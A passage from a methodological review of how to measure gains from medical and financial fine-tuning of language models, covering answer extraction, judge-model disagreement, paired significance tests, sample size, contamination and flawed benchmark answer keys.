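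Exact match gives zero to a model that picks the right option and phrases it the wrong way. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, showed how much this can distort a matched pair. They fine-tuned six general models on the same 534,000 medical examples, tested each against its base on four medical question sets, and then scored the multiple-choice replies in two ways. The strict filter read only the letter after the word "Answer". The lenient one also accepted other phrasings, such as a lone letter in bold or the text of an option near the end of the reply. Four of the six pairs show the range of effects:

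| Base model | Unread replies, base | Unread replies, fine-tuned | Gain, strict filter | Gain, lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 2.7% | 0.1% | +5.28 | +4.86 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.4% | 0.6% | +4.92 | +1.66 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 2.3% | 4.2% | −0.15 | +1.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 0.1% | +0.58 | +0.58 |

About two thirds of OLMo's gain under the strict filter came from learning to write "Answer" before the letter, which made OLMo seem to benefit from the training about as much as Apertus. For EuroLLM 9B, the strict filter instead hid a small gain. The distortion was much larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the filter accepted only "the answer is" followed by a letter in brackets. The base EuroLLM 22B missed that format on 40.7% of questions and its fine-tuned version on 2.0%, so the fine-tuned model appeared to gain 16.2 points. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues rightly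 decline to count this gain as new knowledge.

Following a format is a skill that matters to a hospital whose software reads a letter from a fixed field, but it should be scored separately so that nobody mistakes it for medical knowledge. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026), a study of shortened prompts and replies, follows a cautious rule and does not report a gain in accuracy where the filter could read fewer than 95% of the replies in the reference condition. Of its 80 combinations of model, test and condition, 45 fell below that threshold.

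Even when a program can extract an answer from nearly every reply, its scores may not be comparable across base models. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 general models on 15 tasks and asked each to end with "Final answer". On multiple-choice tasks, automatic matching understated Qwen3 32B by 23.8 points. Only 0.5 of those points were lost because the program failed to find an answer, and the other 23.3 were lost when it compared the extracted text with the answer key. These errors lowered Qwen3 32B by about 18 places in the ranking, while Gemma 3 4B, which matching scored almost without error, rose about six. Comparing a Qwen-based medical model with a Gemma-based one in this way would mostly measure differences in punctuation and phrasing.

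The true scores in that study came from a judge model, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. Judge models do this simple job well. Off-the-shelf Qwen3 14B judged 98.6% of replies to MMLU questions correctly, compared with 88.1% for the matching program.

Constrained decoding and log-probabilities remove the format problem but create others. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) cites earlier findings that a model's most probable first word often doesn't match the answer it goes on to write. In their usual form, both methods also cut out the reasoning, which disadvantages models that reason before answering. In the audit by Jeong and colleagues, switching to constrained decoding helped some medical models and hurt others. Meditron 70B, with no examples in the prompt, went from winning on none of the knowledge sets to winning on 30.8%, while Clinical-Camel and OpenBioLLM 70B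 did worse.

A better method lets each model finish reasoning before asking for its choice in a fixed format. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, found that tight length limits left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models unreadable. Letting models finish and then extracting their choices made 96% to 100% of replies usable for every affected model.

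An adapted model and its base need to be evaluated with the same method. Ren and colleagues, whose survey compares many medical models with their bases, used each developer's own prompt and answer parser where these had been published and a common procedure for everything else, so an adapted model could have a parser built for it while its base had the generic one. The common procedure scored the first and the last answer in each reply separately and reported whichever total was higher for the dataset. This inflates the results slightly, and most for models that change their answer partway through a reply.

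### Accuracy, macro F1 and relative accuracy

For n questions, let a_i be 1 if the adapted model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let b_i be the same for the base model. Then

accuracy of the adapted model = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) / n

relative accuracy = [(a_1 − b_1) + (a_2 − b_2) + … + (a_n − b_n)] / n

Each term in the second sum is +1 when only the adapted model is right, −1 when only the base model is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. Relative accuracy therefore depends only on the questions that exactly one model gets right, which is useful when testing whether a gain could be due to chance.

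Where the answers are not equally common, as on PubMedQA, accuracy needs macro F1 beside it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the right answer is "yes" for 55, "no" for 34 and "maybe" for 11. A model that always replies "yes" scores 55%. Macro F1 exposes it. For each possible answer k, let P_k be the share of the model's k answers that are right, and R_k the share of true k cases that it finds. Then

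F1_k = 2 × P_k × R_k / (P_k + R_k)

macro F1 = the plain average of F1_k over all the possible answers

The always-yes model has an F1 of 0.71 for "yes" and 0 for the other two answers, so its macro F1 is 0.24. Jeong and colleagues added macro F1 for two sets of clinical abbreviations, where some abbreviations are far more common than others. On one set, with no examples in the prompt, three of ten medical models beat their base models on accuracy averaged across abbreviations, and two did on macro F1.

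### One gain, three numbers

Relative accuracy is a difference in percentage points. Developers often divide it by the base model's accuracy and call the result a relative improvement, which has a similar name but can be several times larger. HuatuoGPT-o1 is a good example because its developers applied the method to two base models. Ren and colleagues tested both versions on MR-Bench, their set of treatment decisions from 1,000 real hospital admissions.

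| | Built on Llama 3.1 8B | Built on Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's accuracy | 28.5% | 40.4% |
| Adapted model's accuracy | 37.3% | 41.0% |
| Gain in points | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Gain as a share of the base's accuracy | 31% | 1.5% |
| Reduction in errors | 12% | 1% |

The last two rows are calculated from the same gain. Llama's 8.8-point gain is about 31% of the base model's 28.5% accuracy, but only about 12% of the 71.5% of questions the base model got wrong. A press release could truthfully claim a 31% improvement for a model that still gets 63% of the questions wrong and does worse than a plain Qwen2.5 7B with no medical training.

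Expressing a gain as a percentage of the base model's accuracy inflates the gains of weak models, because the gain is divided by a smaller number. In *Tug of Watts*, Sudhi, Billi and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune 13 general models on medical questions. Qwen3 14B rose from 74.7% to 81.0%, and Gemma 3 1B from 27.3% to 30.2%. Qwen gained 6.3 points and Gemma only 2.9. As a percentage of the starting score, Gemma gained more, 10.5% against 8.4%, although it is probably still doing little better than guessing.

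Readers can also lose track of what a percentage compares. Sudhi and colleagues report a "relative gain" of 64% for the Qwen3 family, but this compares the fine-tuned 14B model with the fine-tuned 0.6B model. It measures the benefit of size, which a reader could easily mistake for the benefit of fine-tuning.

The reduction in errors has the opposite weakness. It looks very large when the base model is already near the ceiling, since going from 98% to 99% halves the errors. But it suits a clinic where someone has to find and correct every mistake, because it measures how much of that work is removed. A buyer choosing between finished models should look at final accuracy, which on MR-Bench favours the Qwen version of HuatuoGPT-o1 despite its tiny gain. The best measure of what the training added is the gain in percentage points, on the same questions for every pair of base and adapted models,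 reported beside the base model's score. The base score matters because a point tends to be harder to gain when the base model is strong, as the questions it still gets wrong are often difficult or have a faulty answer key.

### When another model marks the answers

Multiple-choice tests have an answer key. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of open-ended health advice, has lists of criteria instead. It consists of 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to the summary in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a newer benchmark that borrows its scoring formula. Each criterion carries positive points for something a good reply should do, or negative points for a fault. A judge model, officially GPT-4.1, decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for one conversation is

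score = points of all the criteria that the reply meets / total of the positive points available

and the benchmark score is the average over conversations.

Ren and colleagues print a full example, in which a user asks about massive doses of vitamins for hair regrowth. The reply is graded on 17 criteria, for a maximum of 75 points. It gains 10 points for clearly advising against megadoses, and loses 9 for failing to ask which vitamins the user means and whether they have a deficiency. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, graded the same reply. They disagreed on four criteria, including the 9-point penalty, and GPT-4.1 graded more harshly each time. GPT-4.1-mini wrote in its explanation that the reply hadn't asked the user anything, but still marked the fault as absent. The four criteria are worth 9, 7, 6 and 4 points, so the reply's score differs by 26/75, or 0.35, depending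 on the judge.

Ren and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale when they had both judges mark Qwen2.5 7B's replies to 500 HealthBench conversations. The score was 0.247 with GPT-4.1 and 0.420 with GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated marking by the same judge had a standard deviation of only about 0.016, so the gap between judges is about eleven times the ordinary noise. It is also larger than the HealthBench gain of any of the six models in *MeditronFO*. A developer who scores the adapted model with one judge and copies the base model's score from a paper that used another may therefore report a gain that comes from the change of judge, or miss a real one.

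### How far to trust the judge

Before releasing HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether replies met criteria, and GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against them across "met" and "not met". *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician on five of seven themes and was never in the bottom third. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 of the same cases and got a similar macro F1 of 0.707.

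A score of 0.709 is better than it looks, because physicians often disagree among themselves. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. No judge can agree with both sides of a split, which limits how high any judge can score. Consistently strict or lenient physicians account for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Most of the rest is specific to the particular case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. People writing new test cases can therefore reduce some of the disagreement by giving the full context.

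OpenAI's check covers only the 34 criteria that many conversations share, whereas most criteria belong to a single conversation. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B as their judge, and on the shared criteria it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672). Yet it gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 59.9% on the whole benchmark, against 53.0% in OpenAI's own report, which used GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the subset that uses only shared criteria, Gemma's score was 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1's. Because no constant can convert one judge's scores into another's, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compare models only under the same judge.

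Using one judge for both models in a pair fixes most of this, provided the judge is equally lenient to both, which isn't guaranteed. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also asked three judges to choose between the replies of each fine-tuned model and its base on 516 clinical cases. Counting a tie as half a win, the fine-tuned EuroLLM 9B won 70.7% of comparisons with the first judge, 50.5% with the second and 34.2% with the third. A developer using only one of these judges would have reported a clear gain, no effect or a clear loss, depending on the judge.

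Reply length is one likely source of bias, because longer replies have more chances to meet the grading criteria. All six fine-tuned models wrote longer replies than their bases, and Apertus 8B went from about 1,600 characters to 5,000. OpenAI's evaluation code includes an adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points below that. With the adjustment, Apertus 8B's gain on HealthBench falls from 16.1 points to 6.1, and the small gains of EuroLLM 22B and Gemma 3 27B become losses. Some of the extra text was probably useful, since the main improvement was in completeness, so the adjusted gains may be too low. It is therefore more honest to report gains both with and without the adjustment.

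Stronger judge models seem to agree better. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of online consultations, GPT-5 marked 200 cases. Its agreement with two other recent judge models was 0.87 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and its agreement with physicians was 0.81. This suggests that GPT-4.1-mini's problems were partly due to its being a weak judge. But *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a test of health conversations with teenagers in which a new judge model shifted pass rates by 9 to 22 points for three of four models, so a benchmark designer shouldn't assume that stronger judges will agree.

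*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, has some of the most careful rules so far for judging replies. Two physicians marked existing replies against the criteria and agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria whose wording was identical for both. Their scores for a single conversation differed by 0.235 on average, so one conversation's score is weak evidence even when physicians do the marking. The benchmark rejects a candidate judge if more than 1% of its verdicts remain unreadable after ten retries, or if it gives the same verdict three times on fewer than 90% of criteria. When a judge and a tested model come from the same developer, the benchmark also reports that model's rank under a second judge.

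These rules don't help if the criteria miss the error. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took replies to HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and inserted a single error in each, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. Clinicians who reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench replies judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment in 80.3% of their reviews. The scores often didn't change. The criteria caught errors in facts that their writers had thought to check, but tended to miss unanticipated additions. In one example, a hundredfold overdose left the score practically unchanged. An adapted model that writes fuller answers with more invented details could therefore score higher on HealthBench while becoming more dangerous, so there is good reason to pair the benchmark with a separate check of the facts.

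### Could the gain be luck?

Suppose the replies are all correctly marked. The adapted model may still lead only because the test happened to include questions that suit it. Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, provides a matched pair simple enough to work through by hand. Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, both compressed to 4 bits per weight, answered the 1,273 four-option MedQA questions with the same prompt. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted. Gemma got 591 right (46.4%) and MedGemma 678 (53.3%), a gain of 6.8 points. Buskila reports the totals and the discordant questions, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

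| | MedGemma right | MedGemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma right | 447 | 144 |
| Gemma wrong | 231 | 451 |

McNemar's test ignores the 898 questions on which the models agree, because they carry no information about which model is better. If the two models were equally good, each of the 375 discordant questions would be like a coin toss, and each model would win about 187. MedGemma won 231. The test statistic, with the usual small correction for counting in whole numbers, is

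chi-squared = (|231 − 144| − 1)² / (231 + 144) = 86² / 375 = 19.7

If two models were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty and reach 19.7 about once in 100,000, so luck in the choice of questions is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The paired bootstrap answers the same question with an interval, and it works for any metric, including macro F1 and HealthBench scores:

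1. Draw 1,273 questions at random from the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, keep the results of both models together.
3. Compute the difference between the two models on this new set.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the differences, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

For Buskila's counts this gives an interval of roughly 3.9 to 9.8 points. The calculation must keep the two models' results on each question paired. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would widen the interval to about 3.0 to 10.7, because it ignores that many of the same questions are easy for both models. For the same reason, a reader can't judge a gain by whether the two models' error bars overlap. On this test they would overlap for any gain below about 5.5 points, while the paired test can detect gains well below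 that.

Google's model card gives MedGemma 4B a gain of 13.7 points over Gemma 3 4B on MedQA, twice what Buskila found. The two evaluations used the same questions but differed in the prompt, the compression and the way of answering. The p-value and confidence intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions, so no test on the 1,273 questions can account for those differences. The compressed MedGemma was also built by a member of the public, and Buskila acknowledges that compression may not have affected the two models equally.

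### The retrieval arm

Buskila also tried an alternative to medical training that takes less compute. For each question, a search program added up to three relevant passages to the prompt, drawn from the explanations that come with MedMCQA's training questions. Buskila tested both models with and without these passages.

| | Without passages | With passages | Change | Discordant questions (helped / hurt) |
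|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | +0.9 | 156 / 145 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | −1.9 | 124 / 148 |

Neither change is statistically significant. MedGemma without passages beat Gemma with them by 6.0 points, which is significant, and Buskila concludes that medical knowledge helps small models more in the weights than in the prompt.

That seems right for this library of passages, but exam explanations aren't a clinical reference work, and Buskila says a better source might change the result. The passages' gain for Gemma wasn't significant, but the interval runs from about −1.8 to +3.5 points, so they may have helped by a useful amount that this test was too small to detect. The gain from adaptation was 4.1 points when both models had the passages and 6.8 when neither did, but the study didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. Developers who plan to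 use retrieval in their product should measure the gain from adaptation with retrieval on.

### How many questions does it take?

The smallest gain that a test can reliably detect depends on the share of discordant questions, D, and the number of questions, n. Each question contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the difference, so the variance per question is D − d², where d is the true gain. For small gains d² is negligible, and the standard error of the measured gain is about √(D/n).

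A test at the usual 5% level calls a gain significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To reach that line four times out of five (80% power), the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher. So

smallest detectable gain ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(D/n) = 2.8 × √(D/n)

In Buskila's study D is 375/1,273, or 29.5%, and the result is 2.8 × √(0.295/1,273), which is about 4.3 points. The same rate of disagreement gives these limits for other tests:

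| Test | Questions | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level II, in *FinLoRA* | 77 | about 17 points |
| PubMedQA, the half used for testing | 500 | 6.8 points |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 4.3 points |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 2.4 points |

Rearranging the formula gives the number of questions needed, n ≈ 7.85 × D/d². After fine-tuning on both sides, the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' audit led by 1.6 points on average. Detecting a gain of that size at this rate of disagreement takes 7.85 × 0.295/0.016², or about 9,000 questions, seven times the size of MedQA's test set. With 10% discordant questions, the number falls to about 3,100. A designer can estimate D by running both models on a few hundred validation questions before deciding how large to make the test.

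At this rate of disagreement, none of these tests could reliably detect a gain of one or two points. On a test with 77 questions, a measured gain has to exceed about 12 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant. If the true gain is smaller than that, any significant gain will overstate it.

### Many comparisons, repeated runs

Jeong and colleagues made 89 comparisons between medical models and their base models on medical knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt. Even if no medical model differed from its base, a 95% interval would lie entirely above zero about 2.5% of the time and entirely below zero equally often, so chance alone would produce about two wins and two losses. They found 8 wins and 31 losses. A couple of the wins may therefore be spurious, which weakens the case for medical training a little further, but chance can't account for 31 losses. Jeong and colleagues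 didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they note that a correction would leave fewer significant differences.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Buskila made six, so the threshold becomes 0.83%, and all four comparisons between a Gemma and a MedGemma set-up still pass. With 89 comparisons it would be 0.056%, which is strict enough to miss real gains on small tests. A better plan is to name one main comparison before running anything, typically the average over all the test sets, and to treat the rest as exploration. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues come close to this by reporting an interval for the average gain over four question sets.

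Repeating the test on the same questions does not increase the statistical sample size, which is still 1,273 in Buskila despite 15,276 calls to the models. The three repetitions mainly showed that randomness in the models' word choice hardly mattered, because each set-up gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. Repetition is more useful for long free-text replies, where word choice varies more and the judge also adds noise.

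Training is also partly random. The order of the examples and the random starting values of any new weights depend on a number called the seed, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. The bootstrap doesn't measure this variation, because it resamples questions and keeps the same two models. If accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error on Buskila's test would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the smallest detectable gain from 4.3 to about 5.1. Averaging over five training runs would reduce the smallest detectable gain to about 4.4.

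Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained their main models with a single seed, but ran one recipe twice to show how much the seed affects the results. Their 8-billion-weight model took 7 GPU-hours to train and their 70-billion-weight model took 199, so five runs are cheap for the smaller model but expensive for the larger one. Whether five runs are necessary depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to know whether one released model beats its base needs only that model and enough test questions, but a developer who claims that a method of medical training works on any base model needs several seeds on several bases.

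## Are the test questions sound, and has the model seen them?

A statistically significant gain can still mean little if the adapted model saw the test questions during training or if the answer key is wrong. Resampling the questions can't reveal either problem.

### How test questions get into a model

MedQA's questions have been public since 2020, and copies are on many websites. A base model's training text may therefore include some of the test questions and their answers, which is the simplest form of contamination.

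Adaptation can also expose a model to benchmark questions, because developers of medical models often train on a benchmark's own training questions. In *Med42-v2*, Christophe, Kanithi and colleagues (2024) trained models built on Llama 3 and 3.1 on data that included 180,462 examples from MedMCQA, 11,290 from MedQA, 499 from PubMedQA and 244 from MMLU, then compared them with plain Llama on the same four benchmarks. This is legitimate as long as the test questions stay out, but the paper doesn't state which portions it used. MedQA's official training portion has only 10,178 questions, so the training data probably included validation questions too. A tester who tunes prompts on the validation questions would then be using material the adapted model was trained on.

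This practice raised MedMCQA scores by only 0.5 to 1.6 points across the four pairs of models, so a large leak of the benchmark's test questions is unlikely.

Synthetic data can bring test content into the training set less visibly. The general models that generate fine-tuning examples were probably trained on the real exam questions too, so some of their examples may be close to a test question with the patient's age changed.

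Developers can also train towards a leaderboard. In *LLMs Meet Finance*, Rao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the scores of small models on the Open FinLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on FinBen. Of the leaderboard's 41 datasets, 28 come with training or validation data, which they used directly. For some of the others, they had a model with 1.5 billion weights label related text, put the results into the test's prompt format and trained the same model on them. Training on only 108 such examples raised its F1 score for classifying central bank statements by 22.5%. The model had written those labels itself, so it probably learned more about the format than about finance.

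Rao and colleagues found that training a model on one task could raise or lower its scores on others. When they trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to find names in financial text, its F1 on that task rose from 0.006 to 0.621, but its F1 for recognising cause and effect fell from 0.667 to 0.396. Training on one sentiment dataset raised the score on another from 0.227 to 0.502. A model tuned to improve its ranking may therefore get worse at tasks the ranking leaves out.

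A developer who never trains on test questions can still overfit to them by running the test many times. In *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024) suggest this as one reason for earlier gains on medical exams. If a team trains 20 equally good versions of a model, and any two versions differ in whether they answer correctly on 10% of MedQA questions, the highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 1.2 points above the group's mean by luck. That is most of the 1.6-point average gain that Jeong and colleagues found after fine-tuning both the medical and the general models.

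### Why contamination can favour the adapted model

An adapted model starts with everything its base model has memorised. If the base model's original training data included a tenth of MedQA, both models benefit, and much of the effect cancels out in their relative accuracy. Contamination in the adaptation data doesn't cancel out, because only the adapted model trained on it.

Test questions that leak into the adaptation data can raise a model's score by as much as a typical gain from adaptation. Suppose 5% of the test questions are in that data, and the base model gets 60% of those right. If the adapted model memorises them all, its score rises by 5% × 40%, or 2 points, even if it has learned no other medicine. Further training can also reinforce questions that appeared once in the base model's training data and were only partly memorised.

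Comparing the adapted model with its base model therefore isn't enough to rule out contamination. The developer also has to publish the adaptation data, and Dorfner and colleagues note that the makers of OpenBioLLM did not.

### Ways to look for it, and what they miss

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the test questions is to search its training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This overlap search catches exact copies but misses paraphrases, translations and most synthetic near-copies. It also requires access to the training data, which few developers of base models release.

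When the training data are secret, a tester can question the model instead. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could pick out the original wording of an exam question from slightly altered copies. They used final exams for doctors and dentists from 2015, 2020 and 2026. For MedGemma 27B, the estimated contamination was between 6.6% and 15.5% in 2015 and between 4.7% and 9.5% in 2026. But Google released that model in May 2025, so it can't have seen the 2026 exams. Unless the examiners reuse old questions, the 2026 estimate is entirely error, and the 2015 estimate is not far above it. The test also checks only whether a model recognises the question, not whether it has seen the answer, and answer keys are harder to find online.

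Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed 14 models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They could have done this from memory, but the options also give strong hints, as when all four are rare diseases. Failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove much either, because a model may know the answer to a question it can't recite. Still, accuracy held up on the questions the models couldn't reconstruct, so memorised questions probably don't account for most of the scores.

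Answer options, like questions, can give away the correct answer. In *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), three strong general models typically got 40% to 50% right when shown only the options, where guessing would give 25%.

Shuffling the options catches a model that has memorised "the answer is C", but not one that has memorised the answer's text. Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of shuffling. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, reordered the options for Baichuan-M3, a medical model with 235 billion weights. Its accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but it changed its answer on 16.6% of questions.

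The strongest protection is to use questions written after both models finished training. Even these can resemble old ones, since examiners return to the same diseases, and they are new only until the next generation of models is trained. Dorfner and colleagues came close by choosing recent journal cases and new benchmarks that were unlikely to be in the adaptation data. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenBioLLM 8B scored 30.0% and its base model 64.3%. Leaked exam questions can't explain that gap, because removing an unfair advantage should bring the adapted model down to its base model's score, not 34 points below it. The adaptation or the shared prompt must also have lowered its score.

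### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models reason through exam questions or just recognise familiar answers. They replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician kept the 68 questions where this was now the right choice. Six models answered both versions with chain-of-thought prompts, and all six scored lower on the altered one, by between 9 and 38 points.

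Du and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on 2,382 questions from four medical datasets. The 23 models had to answer without reasoning first, and accuracy fell for 21 of them. The table shows some results from both studies.

| Model | Questions | Original accuracy | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 68 | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
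| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 2,382 | 78.9% | 69.0% | 9.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2,382 | 82.3% | 65.9% | 16.4 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B (medical) | 2,382 | 72.1% | 51.1% | 21.0 |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medical reasoning is the same. But the altered question is harder even for a good reasoner. In the original, a model can pick the best of four options without being sure of it, while in the altered version it has to be confident that three plausible options are all wrong. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show how much doctors' scores would fall. The drops are a good reason to be cautious about relying on these models when the right answer isn't on the list, but they don't measure contamination. Lasik and colleagues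 also found large drops on altered questions, with little sign that models had seen the originals.

A model can do well on this test just by choosing "none" too often, so the test also needs questions that offer "none" but still list the right answer. Lasik and colleagues found this bias in MediPhi, a small medical model. It scored 3.8 points higher on average on their altered Polish questions than on the originals, but 30 points lower on the English ones. They traced the Polish gain to overfitting to the option "None of the answers is correct". *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) offered "none" in 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which lacked the right diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose "none" in only 4 of those 18 cases, but never when the right diagnosis was listed. A model called Laya chose it in 9 of the 18, and also in 32 of the other 52.

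Few of these studies compare an adapted model with its base. Du and colleagues tested Baichuan-M3 and two MedGemma models without their bases, so the 21-point drop can't be attributed to medical training. In the one pair that Lasik and colleagues tested, MedGemma 27B led Gemma 3 27B by 0.8 points on the original questions and trailed it by 5.8 on the altered versions, which also included questions with several correct answers.

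Cocchieri and colleagues compared three medical models with their base models on seven versions of each question, including some with the options shuffled, relabelled, replaced or removed. MedGemma 4B beat Gemma 3 4B on average accuracy, 52.1% to 48.6%, but got all seven versions right on only 3.3% of questions, against 6.3% for Gemma. MediPhi did worse than its base on both measures. Med42 8B did better than Llama 3 8B on both, with 12.9% of questions right in every version against 8.9%. So adaptation can make answers more robust, but higher average accuracy isn't enough to show that it has.

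Removing the answer options brings a test closer to how people use these models, but some questions may make no sense without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question and found that average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without options, with the two MedGemma models falling furthest. Cocchieri and colleagues filtered out questions that couldn't stand alone, which removed more than a quarter of MedMCQA. On the remaining questions, small models often did better without options than with them. Nananukul and Kejriwal's MedGemma results also need checking. The 4B version scored 78.1% overall with options, which is hard to reconcile with the 64.4% on MedQA that Google reports, and they ran it on an outside company's service that may have served a slightly different model.

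### Wrong answer keys and missing pictures

Exam questions can lose figures they depend on when they are converted to text. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a MedQA question about a 60-year-old man with a rare skin condition, which refers to a figure missing from the text version. Medical students removed such questions from the benchmark, along with some that had wrong answer keys. One question in another set, MedExQA, asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key gives the ninth, but the fifth nerve controls the chewing muscles.

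For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google had primary care physicians check MedQA questions for missing information, wrong labels and ambiguity. The physicians judged whether information was missing before they saw the official answer, so that it couldn't sway them. They agreed with one another about label errors 90.5% of the time on questions Google's model had got right and 80.8% of the time on those it had got wrong, so disputed labels were more common among the model's apparent mistakes.

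Flawed questions make very high scores hard to interpret. OpenEvidence's Darwin got every MedQA question right, but a model with perfect medical knowledge should lose points wherever the answer key is wrong or a picture is missing. Unless the company used a corrected version of the test, some of Darwin's score may come from having seen the answers.

Benchmarks that programs helped to build also contain errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical calculations, and found problems in 40 of its 55 types of calculation. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin when reading a patient's note. In another, the reference answer applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. Clinicians agreed with the audit in all seven cases they reviewed.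 The paper proposes keeping the unanswerable questions and changing their reference answers to "not available", which would also test whether a model declines when it should.

Finance has the same problem, as the Travelers question with its impossible equity figure showed. One way to find flawed questions with little effort is to run a dozen models and have an expert check every question on which most of them give the same "wrong" answer, much as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. This will miss questions where the models make the same error as the answer key.

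For a matched pair, random label errors usually make a real gain look slightly smaller. Label errors are more dangerous when the adaptation data come from the same source as the test and contain the same systematic mistakes, because the adapted model can then score higher by learning those mistakes.

### When the model already knows the outcome

Suppose a tester gives a model a company's quarterly report from 2015 and asks whether the share price rose the next day. If the model's training text runs to 2024, that text may include the answer. This is look-ahead leakage, and an overlap search won't find it, because the answer can come from news articles that never mention the test.

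Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, checked for memorization using 45,964 quarterly reports from 2001 to 2024. The models scored each report, and the researchers measured how well the ranking of scores correlated with the ranking of actual returns among companies reporting on the same day. They then replaced every company name, ticker symbol, date and year with a placeholder and ran Qwen3 32B again. Its correlation fell slightly for the day of the market's first reaction, from 0.076 to 0.072, and more for the following day, from 0.039 to 0.028.

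They conclude that the model doesn't depend on recalling outcomes from explicit identifiers, which seems fair for the first day. But the masking left all other numbers in place, and an exact revenue figure can identify a company almost as well as its name. The next-day loss of more than a quarter could come from lost recall or from lost context, since the year of a report is itself useful information.

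Splitting the data by time is a more reliable safeguard. The same study fitted simple statistical models only on past years and tested them on later ones, so they could not have learned from the outcomes they had to predict. Qwen3 32B had a correlation of 0.101, higher than their 0.071 and 0.074, but the comparison is uneven because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and its training data may cover every year in the test.

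For a matched pair, the test should include only events from after both models' training data end. If the base model's text stops in 2023 and the adaptation adds financial news up to the end of 2024, a test on 2024 share prices favors the adapted model because its training data include that year's news. The test therefore has to start in 2025. This greatly reduces the test data, since the study's reports average about 1,900 a year. A single year may also cover only a rising or only a falling market.

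### Exams and everyday work

Even a clean, correctly labelled exam question leaves out much of a clinician's work. The MedQA question about the pregnant woman states that she has no fever and no tenderness over the kidneys. In a clinic, someone has to think to ask about fever and examine her back. The question also guarantees that one of five drugs is right. Ren and colleagues built MR-Bench from hospital records because clinicians make decisions using incomplete evidence that changes as the case develops, under guidelines that also change.

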